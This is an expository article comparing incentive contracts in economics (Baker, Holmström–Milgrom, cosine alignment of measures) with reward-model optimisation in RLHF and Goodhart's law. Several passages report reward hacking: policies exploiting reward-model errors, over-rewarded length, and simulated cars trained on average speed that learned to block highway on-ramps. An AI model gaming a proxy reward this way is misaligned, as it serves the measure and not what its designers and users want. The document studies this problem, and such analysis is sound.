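# How the alignment between a performance measure and true value sets the best strength of incentives, in contracts and in reward learning

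## Paying for a measure that is not the goal

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose actions she cannot fully observe, as when an employer relies on an employee or a client on a lawyer. The principal can try to steer the agent by tying his pay to results. Often, though, no contract can refer to the result she cares about, because nobody can observe it in time or prove it to a court. She then has to pay for something measurable that tends to go along with it. Economists have studied since the early 1990s how strongly pay should depend on such measures. Engineers who train AI models face a similar problem. They cannot write down what a good answer is, so they train the model to score well on an approximation, and they have to decide how strongly to optimize for that score.

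### The scientist and the patents

Suppose a firm employs a scientist to produce valuable inventions. An invention's value may not become clear for ten years, and even then the two sides could dispute it, so the firm pays him for patents, which anyone can count. Unlike the firm, the scientist knows which ideas will be easy to patent. Once he is paid per patent, he turns to those ideas first, and the firm ends up with many patents on small variations. He hasn't lied, and he may well be working harder than before. The firm could also have had a sound reason for choosing patents, because among scientists on a flat salary, those with more patents may really have produced more of value.

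V is the true value (the worth of the inventions) and P is the performance measure (the number of patents). The standard contract in this literature is linear. The agent receives a salary s plus a piece rate b for each unit of the measure, so his pay is s + bP. The piece rate is the strength of the incentive. Linearity is partly a convenience, but Holmström (2016) also argues for it in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, using the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far short of the target near the end of the month, or has already passed it, she may push sales into the next month to get a head start. Under a linear contract, the next sale earns her the same amount however much she has already sold, so she no longer has this reason to delay it.

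Economists usually assume that the agent's cost of effort, c(e), is convex, meaning that each further hour is harder to give than the one before. He raises his effort until the last bit of it costs him as much as it adds to his pay, so a higher b induces more effort. The participation constraint requires that his pay, minus his cost of effort, be at least what another job would give him. If the firm induces him to work harder, it must compensate him through the salary, so the firm ultimately bears the cost of his effort. The firm therefore does best with the b that maximises the surplus, which is true value minus the agent's cost of effort and the cost of any risk he bears. The salary only determines how the firm and the agent divide that surplus. The first-best is the outcome the firm would reach if it could contract on true value directly.

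Risk is the older explanation for weak incentives. A measure usually contains some luck, which economists call noise and describe by its variance σ². An agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for an income that varies with luck. In the standard model this compensation is ½ρb²σ², where b is the strength of the incentive and ρ is his risk aversion, so stronger incentives cost more when the measure is noisier. If he does not mind risk, ρ is zero and this cost disappears. A simple contract can then achieve the first-best. Holmström describes it as renting the business to the agent, who pays a fixed fee, keeps everything he produces, and so has every reason to produce the right amount.

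George Baker showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) that risk neutrality does not in general give the firm the first-best outcome when it pays for P rather than V. Suppose, for example, that a unit of effort on easy ideas yields three patents and one unit of value, while a unit of effort on hard ideas yields one patent and three units of value. The vectors of marginal products are then v = (1, 3) for value and p = (3, 1) for patents. Let the cost of effort be half the sum of the squares of the two efforts. A scientist who earns b per patent then chooses efforts of 3b and b. At every piece rate, he spends three times as much effort on easy ideas as on hard ones, whereas the first-best efforts are 1 and 3. At b = 1 his effort costs him 5 units, the same as the first-best effort would, but it produces 6 units of value instead of 10.

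There is no luck anywhere in this example. What goes wrong is distortion: the measure responds to effort in different proportions than true value does, so pay sends effort to the wrong actions, and raising b gives more effort in the same wrong proportions. The firm cannot fix this by paying extra for hard patents, since only the scientist can tell which they are. A natural gauge of the trouble is the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors,

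$$\cos\theta=\frac{v\cdot p}{|v|\,|p|},$$

which is 0.6 here. Call this the alignment of the measure. It is 1 when v and p point the same way and 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Note that the length of p plays no part in it: counting every patent twice would change the sensible piece rate but would leave the alignment where it was.

### Training a model on a learned reward

A language model can be treated as a policy that, given a prompt x, produces each possible response y with probability π(y|x). Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model. The model that enters this last step is the base policy, π₀.

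People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model, a second neural network, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. If Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the usual training loss for the pair is log(1 + e^(−Δ)). The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher, and it grows steadily as that response falls further below the other. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the scale has no natural zero. The score is the proxy reward, written R̃ below. The gold reward, R, is what people really want from a response.

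Outside the laboratory nobody has R as a number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a large reward model play the part of the human. Its scores were the gold reward by definition. It labelled pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers could then read off both rewards while they optimised against one of them. (The gold reward first rose and later fell.)

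Developers have two common ways to optimise against a proxy. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model as it is: the base policy writes n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means more selection. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself, step by step, so that responses with a high proxy reward become more likely. If the proxy reward were all that counted, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy could exploit the reward model's errors, and so RLHF typically includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

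$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big]\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here β is the optimisation pressure, which is the inverse of the penalty weight that many papers call β. The best policy is exactly the base policy with each response's probability multiplied by e raised to the power βR̃, and the results rescaled to add up to one.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what this does. Asked a political question, a base model gives a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user prefers the neutral response, which has a reward of 2, while the left-leaning one has a reward of 1. With β = 1, the optimised model gives the neutral response only 23% of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to the base model. If the provider of the reward model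 exaggerates the rewards to 0 and 3, the share rises to 69%. Tripling β with the original rewards would have the same effect, since only the product of β and the difference in rewards matters. Scaling up the reward is therefore equivalent to loosening the penalty, much as a firm can double an incentive by doubling b or by counting each patent twice.

The penalty needs some way to say how far the policy has moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual choice, and chi-squared divergence is an alternative to it:

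$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right],\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}-1\right].$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus one. Both averages are taken over the new policy's responses, and both are zero when the policy has not changed. A once-rare response that has become a thousand times as likely counts as about 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. In best-of-n sampling, if no two responses tie, the KL divergence from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n and the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For n = 1,000, these are about 5.9 and 499.

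Rare responses matter because the proxy is least trustworthy for them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of the base policy. Outside that behaviour, the two may differ by any amount. In one test case, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two go together in ordinary driving, but cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the highway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. Like the patent count, average speed was a reasonable choice given how people behaved before anyone rewarded it.

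The proxy does not have to come from human comparisons. Lambert's *Lecture 10* covers a newer variant, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, such as a check of a final answer. This variant runs the same loop but has different conventions for the penalty.

### A table of counterparts

The two problems line up as follows.

| Incentive contract | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Agent's effort | Change of policy away from the base policy |
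| Cost of effort, c(e) | Divergence from the base policy |
| Performance measure, P | Proxy reward |
| True value, V | Gold reward |
| Piece rate, b | Optimisation pressure, β (inverse of the penalty weight) |

The table pairs the two problems because they have the same mathematical form. Multiplying the training objective by β does not change its solution, and the policy then maximises β times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence. The scientist maximises b times the measure minus the cost of effort. Both objectives are an incentive strength times a measure, minus a convex cost of moving away from the starting point. When the incentive strength is zero, the scientist adds no effort and the model stays at its base policy.

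Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that misspecified rewards, like incomplete contracts, are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan around them. Drawing on the economics of multitasking, they advise that a designer may do better to reward the measurable part of a job less than she could. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same economic models, including Baker's, to reward hacking, in which an AI model earns a high proxy reward through behaviour nobody wanted. Wang and colleagues treat the provider of the reward model as a leader who moves first and the language model as a follower who responds, and they describe this set-up as conceptually related to contract design.

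The table is still a hypothesis, and it might fail in at least two places. First, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a human agent arrives with interests of his own, whereas an AI system gets its goal from the designer. A language model has no outside offers, so there is no participation constraint, and the designer does not have to compensate anyone for KL divergence. With a perfect measure, a firm that could pay for true value itself would stop at b = 1, because it ends up bearing the cost of the agent's effort, whereas a designer who had the gold reward itself, and wanted nothing else, would have no use for the penalty and would raise β without limit. Second, noise hurts in the contract because the agent dislikes risk, and nothing in the training objective corresponds to ρ.

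Both fields also cite Goodhart's law, usually as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, was that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that the law covers, two of which matter here.

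Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure equals the goal plus some error. Selecting for a high measure then also selects for positive error, so the goal rises by less than the measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches unusual cases where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model may have learned from its training data that longer answers are better, and go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

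Three questions determine whether the table shows more than a resemblance. How much does misalignment lower the best incentive strength when the agent does not mind risk and the principal can set only b? Does the correlation r between proxy and gold reward play the same role in setting β that cos θ plays in setting b? And does regressional Goodhart correspond to the economists' noise, and extremal Goodhart to their distortion? There is reason to be wary of this last pairing, even though it looks natural. A scientist chooses his effort before luck affects his patent count, so he cannot select for that luck, whereas a reward model's errors are already in place when the search begins, and best-of-n sampling picks among them.

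## How misalignment lowers the best piece rate

When risk is the only reason for weak incentives, the best piece rate has a simple formula. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives it for an agent with one kind of effort, e, whose output is e plus luck. Paid b per unit of output, he works until the marginal cost of effort, c′(e), equals b. The surplus is then e − c(e) − ½ρb²σ², and the piece rate that maximises it is

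$$b^*=\frac{1}{1+\rho\sigma^2c''},$$

where c″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with effort. If the agent dislikes risk, b* lies between 0 and 1. If he does not mind it, ρ is zero and b* is exactly 1. A firm might therefore find b = 1 too expensive because of the risk, but it could never find that b = 1 makes a risk-neutral agent work too hard, or at the wrong things.

Gibbons admits he is somewhat embarrassed that this model cannot represent even the problem in the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 management article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". The model has no B, because output is both what the firm pays for and everything it wants. Economists have added B in two ways. In Baker's 1992 model, the agent has one kind of effort but knows better than the firm when that effort is worth making. In the multitask model, the agent has several kinds of effort, and the measure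 responds too much to some and too little to others. Both models give the same formula for the best piece rate.

### An agent who knows more than the firm

Autor (2003), in the lecture notes *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, goes through Baker's derivation line by line. Suppose the scientist who earns a bonus per patent decides only how hard to work each month, and that the worth of his work depends on the kind of idea he has that month, called the state of the world, z. With effort e, he produces value V(e, z) and P(e, z) patents. He and the firm agree on a salary s and a piece rate b before either knows z. He then learns z and picks his effort, but the firm never learns z. Both are risk-neutral. The scientist's private knowledge is essential because, as Autor notes, a firm that also knew z could specify the right effort for each state, which would be as good as contracting on V.

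Write Vₑ and Pₑ for the marginal products, the amounts by which a little more effort raises value and the measure. Both depend on z. In each state the scientist works until the last bit of effort costs him what it earns him:

$$b\,P_e=c'(e).$$

The firm wants the b that maximises the expected surplus. If it raises b slightly, his effort in each state changes by de/db. Each extra unit of effort adds Vₑ in value and c′(e) in cost, and at the best piece rate the gains and losses cancel on average:

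$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(V_e-c'(e)\big)\frac{de}{db}\right]=0.$$

Replacing c′(e) with bPₑ and solving for b gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[V_e\,de/db]}{\mathbb{E}[P_e\,de/db]}.$$

To find how strongly effort responds to b, differentiate the scientist's own condition. The result is de/db = Pₑ/(c″ − bPₑₑ), where Pₑₑ is the change in Pₑ as effort grows. Autor treats the denominator as the same in every state, which is exactly right when the measure is linear in effort and the cost of effort is quadratic. It then cancels, leaving

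$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[V_eP_e]}{\mathbb{E}[P_e^2]}.$$

Baker's own example has two equally likely states. In one, a unit of effort adds 5 to the measure and 10 to value. We can think of this as a month when the scientist has a valuable idea that is hard to patent. In the other, a unit of effort adds 10 to the measure and 5 to value, as in a month when he has a modest idea that is easy to patent. The average of VₑPₑ is 50 and the average of Pₑ² is 62.5, so b* is 0.8, even though the correlation between the two marginal products is −1. The best piece rate is positive because the scientist's effort is worth something in both kinds of month, and he would make none if the rate were zero or negative.

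If the cost of effort is ½e², his choices at that piece rate look like this:

| Kind of month | Measure per unit of effort | Value per unit of effort | First-best effort | Effort at b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable idea, hard to patent | 5 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Modest idea, easy to patent | 10 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

In the months when he should work half as hard as in the others, he works twice as hard. The surplus averages 20 a month, compared with 31.25 at the first-best and 18.75 at b = 1.

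The best single piece rate, b* = 0.8, is a weighted average of the rates the firm would choose if it could set a separate one for each kind of month. Those rates are Vₑ/Pₑ, which is 2 in the hard months and 0.5 in the easy ones, and their weights are proportional to Pₑ², here 25 and 100. The weights are squares because a piece rate that misses the ideal causes an error in effort proportional to Pₑ, and the loss grows with the square of that error. The same miss therefore causes a larger loss in the months when patents come easily, which in this example are also the months when the ideal rate is low.

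This loss arises because the scientist's effort varies with the wrong signal and the cost of effort is convex. Risk plays no part, since he is risk-neutral and values any gamble over patents at its average. If he had to choose his effort before finding out what kind of idea he had, with everything else unchanged, he would expect each marginal product to be 7.5. He would then choose an effort of 7.5b every month, and the best piece rate would be 1. The surplus would be about 28.1, compared with the 20 that the firm gets from a better-informed scientist. The number of patents would still vary with z, but he could no longer respond to that variation. Such randomness distorts a risk-neutral agent's effort only if he learns of it before acting.

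Baker applies the model to the gaming of performance measures and to sales commissions based on revenue. The model fits these commissions because revenue and profit rise together in most sales, and the salesperson knows better than the firm when they don't.

### Why the best rate is a regression coefficient

As Autor remarks, E[VₑPₑ]/E[Pₑ²] is the coefficient from a regression of Vₑ on Pₑ without an intercept. It is the slope of the line through zero that best predicts the marginal product of effort on value from its marginal product on the measure.

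With quadratic costs one can see why a regression turns up in a problem about pay. The first-best effort in each state equals Vₑ, the scientist's actual effort is bPₑ, and the firm loses half the square of the gap between them:

$$\text{first-best surplus}-\text{surplus}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_e-bP_e)^2\big].$$

Choosing b to minimize this is ordinary least squares without an intercept. An intercept would represent effort that the firm gets regardless of Pₑ. The salary cannot induce that effort, because the scientist receives his salary however little he works.

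If the firm could observe effort, but still not z, it could supply the missing intercept with a contract that Autor describes. The firm pays one rate, b₁, on the number of patents it would expect from the scientist's effort, and another, b₂, on the actual number minus the expected number. The best b₁ is E[Vₑ]/E[Pₑ], and the best b₂ is the slope of the regression with an intercept included. In the two-state example, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is −1. A unit of effort then earns the scientist 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 in a hard month and 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 in an easy month. These amounts equal the value of that effort to the firm, so he chooses the first-best efforts.

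Under this contract, the firm pays the scientist for working and deducts something for each patent beyond the number it expected. The deduction makes sense because a correlation of −1 gives perfect information with the sign reversed. If the firm pays for patents alone, it has to use a single rate both to get the scientist to work and to get him to use what he knows. In this example, the first requires a positive rate and the second a negative one.

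To see the role of the correlation in the single-rate contract, choose the units of P and V so that both marginal products have an average of 1. Let σᵥ and σₚ be their standard deviations across states. Then

$$b^*=\frac{1+\mathrm{corr}(V_e,P_e)\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_p}{1+\sigma_p^2}.$$

Autor interprets σᵥ as the amount of valuable information the agent has, so if it is small, there is little reason for effort to vary from state to state. In Baker's example, both standard deviations are 1/3 in these units and the correlation is −1, so b* is (1 − 1/9)/(1 + 1/9), or 0.8 again. If the correlation were 1 and the standard deviations were equal, b* would be 1 and the firm would achieve the first-best outcome. The sign of b* does not depend on the correlation alone, because b* is positive as long as the covariance of the marginal products is above −1.

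The denominator has σₚ² where the risk formula has ρσ²c″. The similarity is misleading because this denominator does not contain ρ, and σₚ² is the variance of something the agent can see before he acts.

A poor measure can also call for a piece rate of 1 or higher. Suppose the two marginal products are perfectly correlated, but the one for the measure varies only half as much (σᵥ = 0.6 and σₚ = 0.3). Then b* is about 1.08, because the scientist responds too little to his good months and a stronger incentive partly makes up for that. If Pₑ is the same in every state, b* is exactly 1, even though he doesn't use his knowledge at all. To say that misalignment lowers the best piece rate, we therefore need a benchmark other than 1, which the multitask model provides.

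### Several kinds of effort

The two rows of the scientist's table could also be two kinds of idea that he works on in the same month, instead of two different months. Averages over states then become sums over tasks, and the algebra stays the same. Gibbons credits this multitask model to Holmström and Milgrom, who published it in 1991. The agent now chooses a list of efforts, a = (a₁, a₂, …), at a cost of ½|a|², half the sum of their squares. True value is v·a, and the measure is p·a plus noise with variance σ².

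Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, solves the problem for a risk-averse agent by using his certainty equivalent, which is the sure income, with no work attached, that he would find exactly as good as the job. If he is equally able at every task, this is

$$s+b\,p\cdot a-\tfrac12|a|^2-\tfrac12\rho b^2\sigma^2.$$

It is largest when a = bp, so the piece rate changes only what Thiele calls the intensity of effort, not its allocation across tasks. Putting a = bp into the surplus gives b(v·p) − ½b²(p·p + ρσ²), and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

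$$b^*=\frac{v\cdot p}{p\cdot p+\rho\sigma^2}=\frac{|v|}{|p|}\cdot\cos\theta\cdot\frac{1}{1+\rho\sigma^2/|p|^2}.$$

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, traces the solution to Feltham and Xie (1994). Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, express it in terms of the cosine, following Baker (2002).

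Gibbons calls |v|/|p| scaling and cos θ alignment. Scaling is the benchmark that was missing above, the piece rate a firm would choose for a risk-neutral agent if a measure of the same length pointed in exactly the direction of v. Misalignment always lowers the best rate relative to that benchmark, multiplying it by cos θ. The last factor is the effect of risk. It is 1 when ρ is zero, which leaves (v·p)/(p·p), Baker's 1992 formula with sums in place of averages. His 0.8 is also the cosine of the angle between (10, 5) and (5, 10), because the two vectors have the same length.

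For the scientist who divides his time between easy and hard ideas, with v = (1, 3) and p = (3, 1), the formula gives b* = 6/10 = 0.6. Lowering b from 1 to 0.6 raises the surplus from 1 unit to 1.8, but the first-best surplus is 5.

Gibbons gives simple cases of misalignment. A measure may leave out a valuable task, as with v = (1, 1) and p = (1, 0), or respond to a worthless one, as with v = (1, 0) and p = (1, 1). One of Gibbons's examples of the second kind is the retailer Sears, which until 1992 paid its auto-repair mechanics on the profits from repairs, leading them to mislead customers into authorising repairs they did not need. The cosine is about 0.71 in both cases, and in both the firm can get at most half of the first-best surplus. But without risk the best piece rate is 1 in the first case and only ½ in the second. This difference comes entirely from scaling. When a valuable task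 is missing, the firm can still pay the full rate for the other one, but when a worthless task is included, every increase in b also leads to more worthless work.

### Gross value keeps rising

Thiele cites an example from Kerr in which university teachers concentrate on research because the university can assess it more easily than teaching. Suppose a unit of research effort is worth 3 and a unit of teaching effort 4, so v = (3, 4), and the university pays only for publications, with p = (5, 0). The example leaves risk out for now. The first-best efforts are 3 and 4, which give a surplus of 12.5.

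Both vectors have length 5 and the cosine is 15/25, so b* is 0.6. At that rate the professor puts in 3 units of research, which is the right amount, and does no teaching. The surplus is 4.5, which is 8 below the maximum. The other 8 would come from teaching, which no piece rate on publications can induce.

Now suppose that the university raises the rate, perhaps because it is disappointed with the results:

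| Piece rate b | Research effort | Gross value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Gross value equals b(v·p), or 15b, so it keeps rising as b increases. Surplus falls beyond b = 0.6, because each additional unit of research then costs the professor more than the 3 units of value it adds. Someone who compared departments by output alone would correctly conclude that stronger incentives raise output, but would miss the increase in pay. If the professor's alternatives are worth nothing to him, his expected pay has to equal his cost of effort, so between b = 0.6 and b = 1.2 the university's spending on him rises from 4.5 to 18 while the value it receives rises from 9 to 18.

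In this model, as b increases, V falls from the start if the cosine is negative and rises without limit if it is positive, so only a principal who bears the cost of effort has a reason to stop at 0.6. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose and then fell, which the linear model alone cannot explain.

Now suppose the university finds a measure that also responds to teaching, with p = (4, 3). This measure still favours research, while value depends more on teaching. Its length is again 5, but the cosine is now 24/25, so the best piece rate rises to 0.96. The professor's efforts are 3.84 and 2.88, and the surplus is 11.52 out of a possible 12.5.

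Budde splits the surplus at the best piece rate into three factors:

$$\text{surplus}=\tfrac12|v|^2\times\cos^2\theta\times\frac{1}{1+\rho\sigma^2/|p|^2}.$$

The first factor, ½|v|², is the first-best surplus. Since a = bp, the university can obtain only combinations of effort on the line through zero in the direction of p. The first-best combination is v. Without risk, the university does best at the point on the line nearest to v. This point is a distance |v|cos θ from zero, and the surplus there is half the square of that distance, which is why the cosine appears squared.

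Because of the square, the university loses little surplus when the misalignment is small but much of it when the misalignment is large. The measure (4, 3) is about 16 degrees away from v, and using it loses 8% of the first-best surplus. The measure (5, 0) is about 53 degrees away, and using it loses 64%.

### Adding noise

Now suppose the professor dislikes risk, with ρσ² = 25. Since |p|² is also 25 for both of the university's measures, the risk factor is ½, which halves both the best piece rate and the surplus. The table includes a perfectly aligned measure of the same length for comparison.

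| Measure p | cos θ | b*, no risk | Surplus, no risk | b*, ρσ² = 25 | Surplus, ρσ² = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 11.52 | 0.48 | 5.76 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 2.25 |

Either misalignment or noise can make a weak incentive optimal. A university might pay 0.6 per unit because its measure ignores teaching, or because its measure is perfectly aligned but noisy (with ρσ² at about 16.7). The surplus is 7.5 with the noisy measure but only 4.5 with the distorted one, because the surplus is proportional to the risk factor and to the square of the cosine. For the same reduction in the piece rate, misalignment therefore lowers the surplus more than noise does.

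Gibbons's broader claim that "alignment is more important than noise" is too strong as a general ranking. It comes from a version of the model with a risk-neutral agent, where noise cannot matter. If the agent is risk-averse, a perfectly aligned measure with ρσ² equal to twice |p|² yields a third of the first-best surplus, slightly less than the 36% that the university gets by paying for publications when there is no noise.

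Kaarbøe and Olsen point out a further complication, which is that b* does not always move in the same direction as the length of p. For a given σ², it rises with |p| until |p|² equals ρσ² and falls after that. Keep ρσ² at 25 and take three measures that all ignore teaching, with p equal to (2.5, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0). The best piece rates are 0.24, 0.3 and 0.24, while the surplus goes from 0.9 to 2.25 to 3.6. When the measure hardly responds to effort, a strong incentive would mostly expose the professor to luck. When it responds very strongly, a small rate is enough to make him work. (Merely counting each publication twice would also multiply σ² by four, so b* would fall by half and the surplus would stay the same.)

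A performance measure P can correlate highly with value V without being a good measure, because shared luck, which enters through the noise term, is one of several reasons the two move together. Gibbons calls equating high correlation with a good measure a persistent confusion, and Baker addressed it in a 2000 paper. Gibbons's example is a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may correlate highly, but earnings reflect only short-run actions, and managers whose pay depends on earnings will neglect the long run.

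Suppose value V depends on only one task, the measure P depends on only another, and the same shock hits both V and P. Under any fixed contract the agent's efforts are constant, so all the variation in P and V comes from the shock, and their correlation is exactly 1. But the cosine between p and v is zero, and paying for the measure is useless. Conversely, if p points in the same direction as v but P contains a lot of luck of its own, the correlation may be close to zero, yet a risk-neutral agent will still deliver the first-best. The firm needs to know how P and V respond to the same change in the agent's behaviour. Records of past results reveal this only to the extent that the results varied because of behaviour rather than luck.

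The formula sets b* to zero only when the cosine is zero, so the university should still pay 0.6 for publications even though they reflect nothing of its most valuable task. Holmström (2018) is more pessimistic, advising in the slides for his Nobel lecture that little or no incentive may be best if an important task is hard to measure. The disagreement comes from the cost of effort. With a cost of ½|a|², an hour of research does not make an hour of teaching any harder, so paying for publications does not reduce this professor's teaching, and he would not have taught anyway. Holmström has in mind tasks that compete for the agent's attention. If a professor has a fixed number of hours, paying him to publish takes time from his students, and paying him less for publications is one of the few ways the university can get him to teach.

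## Where the simple rule needs correcting

The rule that a less aligned measure calls for a weaker incentive assumes that tasks are equally hard and do not interact. Real work seldom meets both conditions. For example, keeping good notes makes a chemist's next experiment easier.

### Tasks that help or hinder each other

Budde gives an example with v = (1, 0) and p = (1, 1). Suppose a chemist's experiments are valuable, his notes are worth nothing in themselves, and the measure counts both equally. His cost of effort is a₁² + a₂² − a₁a₂, where the last term makes each task easier the more he does of the other. Even a firm that could contract on value would therefore want some notes. The first-best efforts are 2/3 on experiments and 1/3 on notes, and the surplus is 1/3.

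If the firm pays b per unit of the measure, the chemist supplies b of each task. The surplus is then b − b², which reaches its maximum of ¼ at b = ½. The firm gets three quarters of the first-best surplus, although the squared cosine of the angle between v and p is only ½. The table compares this case with two others, one in which the tasks do not interact and one in which each makes the other harder.

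| Interaction | Cost of effort | Best b | Surplus | First-best surplus | Share obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks help each other | a₁² + a₂² − a₁a₂ | ½ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| None | a₁² + a₂² | ½ | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Tasks hinder each other | a₁² + a₂² + a₁a₂ | ½ | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The best piece rate is the same in every row because the two tasks enter both the measure and the costs in the same way, so the chemist always divides his effort equally. The rows differ in how close this equal division comes to what the firm would want. If notes make experiments easier, the equal division is nearly right.

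Budde therefore replaces the squared cosine with an index that includes costs. If the cost of effort is aᵀKa, where K is a matrix that describes how the tasks interact, the index is

$$\cos^2\gamma=\frac{(v^{\top}K^{-1}p)^2}{(v^{\top}K^{-1}v)\,(p^{\top}K^{-1}p)}.$$

It equals 3/4 when the tasks help each other. (It would be 1/4 in the last row of the table, because the formula allows the firm to ask for a negative amount of notes.) The relevant alignment is between the actions that the pay induces and the first-best actions, but the angle between them has to be measured in suitable units. In the original units, the squared cosine between efforts of (2, 1) and (1, 1) is 0.9 rather than 3/4.

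Budde finds the right units by redefining the tasks so that they no longer interact. Let x = √3(a₁ − a₂)/2 and y = (a₁ + a₂)/2. The cost is then x² + y², v becomes (1/√3, 1), p becomes (0, 2), and the ordinary squared cosine is 3/4. But x stands for experiments minus notes, which nobody could assign as a task.

Without risk, a perfectly aligned measure still achieves the first-best, whatever the costs. With risk it can lose to a distorted one. Budde compares the chemist's measure, now with a noise variance of 2, with a perfectly aligned measure p = (1, 0) that has a noise variance of 1. Both have the same signal-to-noise ratio, |p|²/σ² = 1. If the tasks help each other, the best surpluses are

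$$\frac{4}{12+18\rho}\ \text{ with the aligned measure and }\ \frac{1}{4+4\rho}\ \text{ with the distorted one.}$$

The two measures yield equal surplus at ρ = 2, and above that the firm prefers the distorted one. A piece rate of b raises the aligned measure by 2b/3 and the distorted measure by 2b. The response is three times as large but the variance is only twice as large, so the firm gets more effort for the risk it imposes. This advantage is small and never exceeds 12.5%. At ρ = 4, the surplus is 0.048 with the aligned measure and 0.050 with the distorted one.

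Budde credits the underlying objection to Schnedler's 2003 working paper, *On the Prudence of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, which showed that an undistorted measure guarantees the least misallocation of effort only under restrictive assumptions about costs. *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* (Schnedler, 2006) gives the exact condition. Among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, the aligned one is best for every possible v only if all tasks are equally costly and do not interact.

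The rule fails even when tasks differ only in difficulty. Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, v = (1, 1), but the first is three times as costly, so the cost of effort is ½(3a₁² + a₂²). If ρ equals the signal-to-noise ratio, the best measure under Schnedler's formula is proportional to (1, 2) and yields a surplus of 0.292, compared with 0.267 for the aligned measure. The best measure favours the easy task, even though the agent is already inclined to neglect the hard one, because effort on the easy task responds more to each unit of pay. The firm accepts a worse allocation of effort in return for more effort at the same risk. To choose this measure, it has to know the agent's costs, which he has an incentive to misrepresent.

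### Why piece rates are hard to compare

A high piece rate does not necessarily mean a well-aligned measure, because the rate also depends on the measure's units. For the professor with v = (3, 4), the best rate on publications was 0.6 with p = (5, 0). If the university counts publications in units five times as large, so that p = (1, 0), the best rate is 3. Comparing this with the best rate of 0.96 on the broader measure, p = (4, 3), would wrongly suggest that the university gives its strongest incentives on its worst measure.

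Thiele makes the related point that measures must be on the same scale before their value can be compared. For piece rates, this means dividing b* by the scaling factor. Without risk, the result is the cosine, which is 0.6 for publications in either unit and 0.96 for the broader measure. When tasks interact, the lengths need the same cost correction as the angle. When the chemist's notes begin to help his experiments, the corrected cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.87, but the corrected ratio of the lengths falls from 0.71 to 0.58. Their product, the piece rate, therefore stays at ½ even though his actions have become better aligned.

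### Tasks that compete for attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider teachers who teach both basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they assume no test can. If the teacher does some of both, the best piece rate on the measurable task is

$$b^*=\frac{v_1-v_2\,c_{12}/c_{22}}{1+\rho\sigma^2\,(c_{11}-c_{12}^2/c_{22})}.$$

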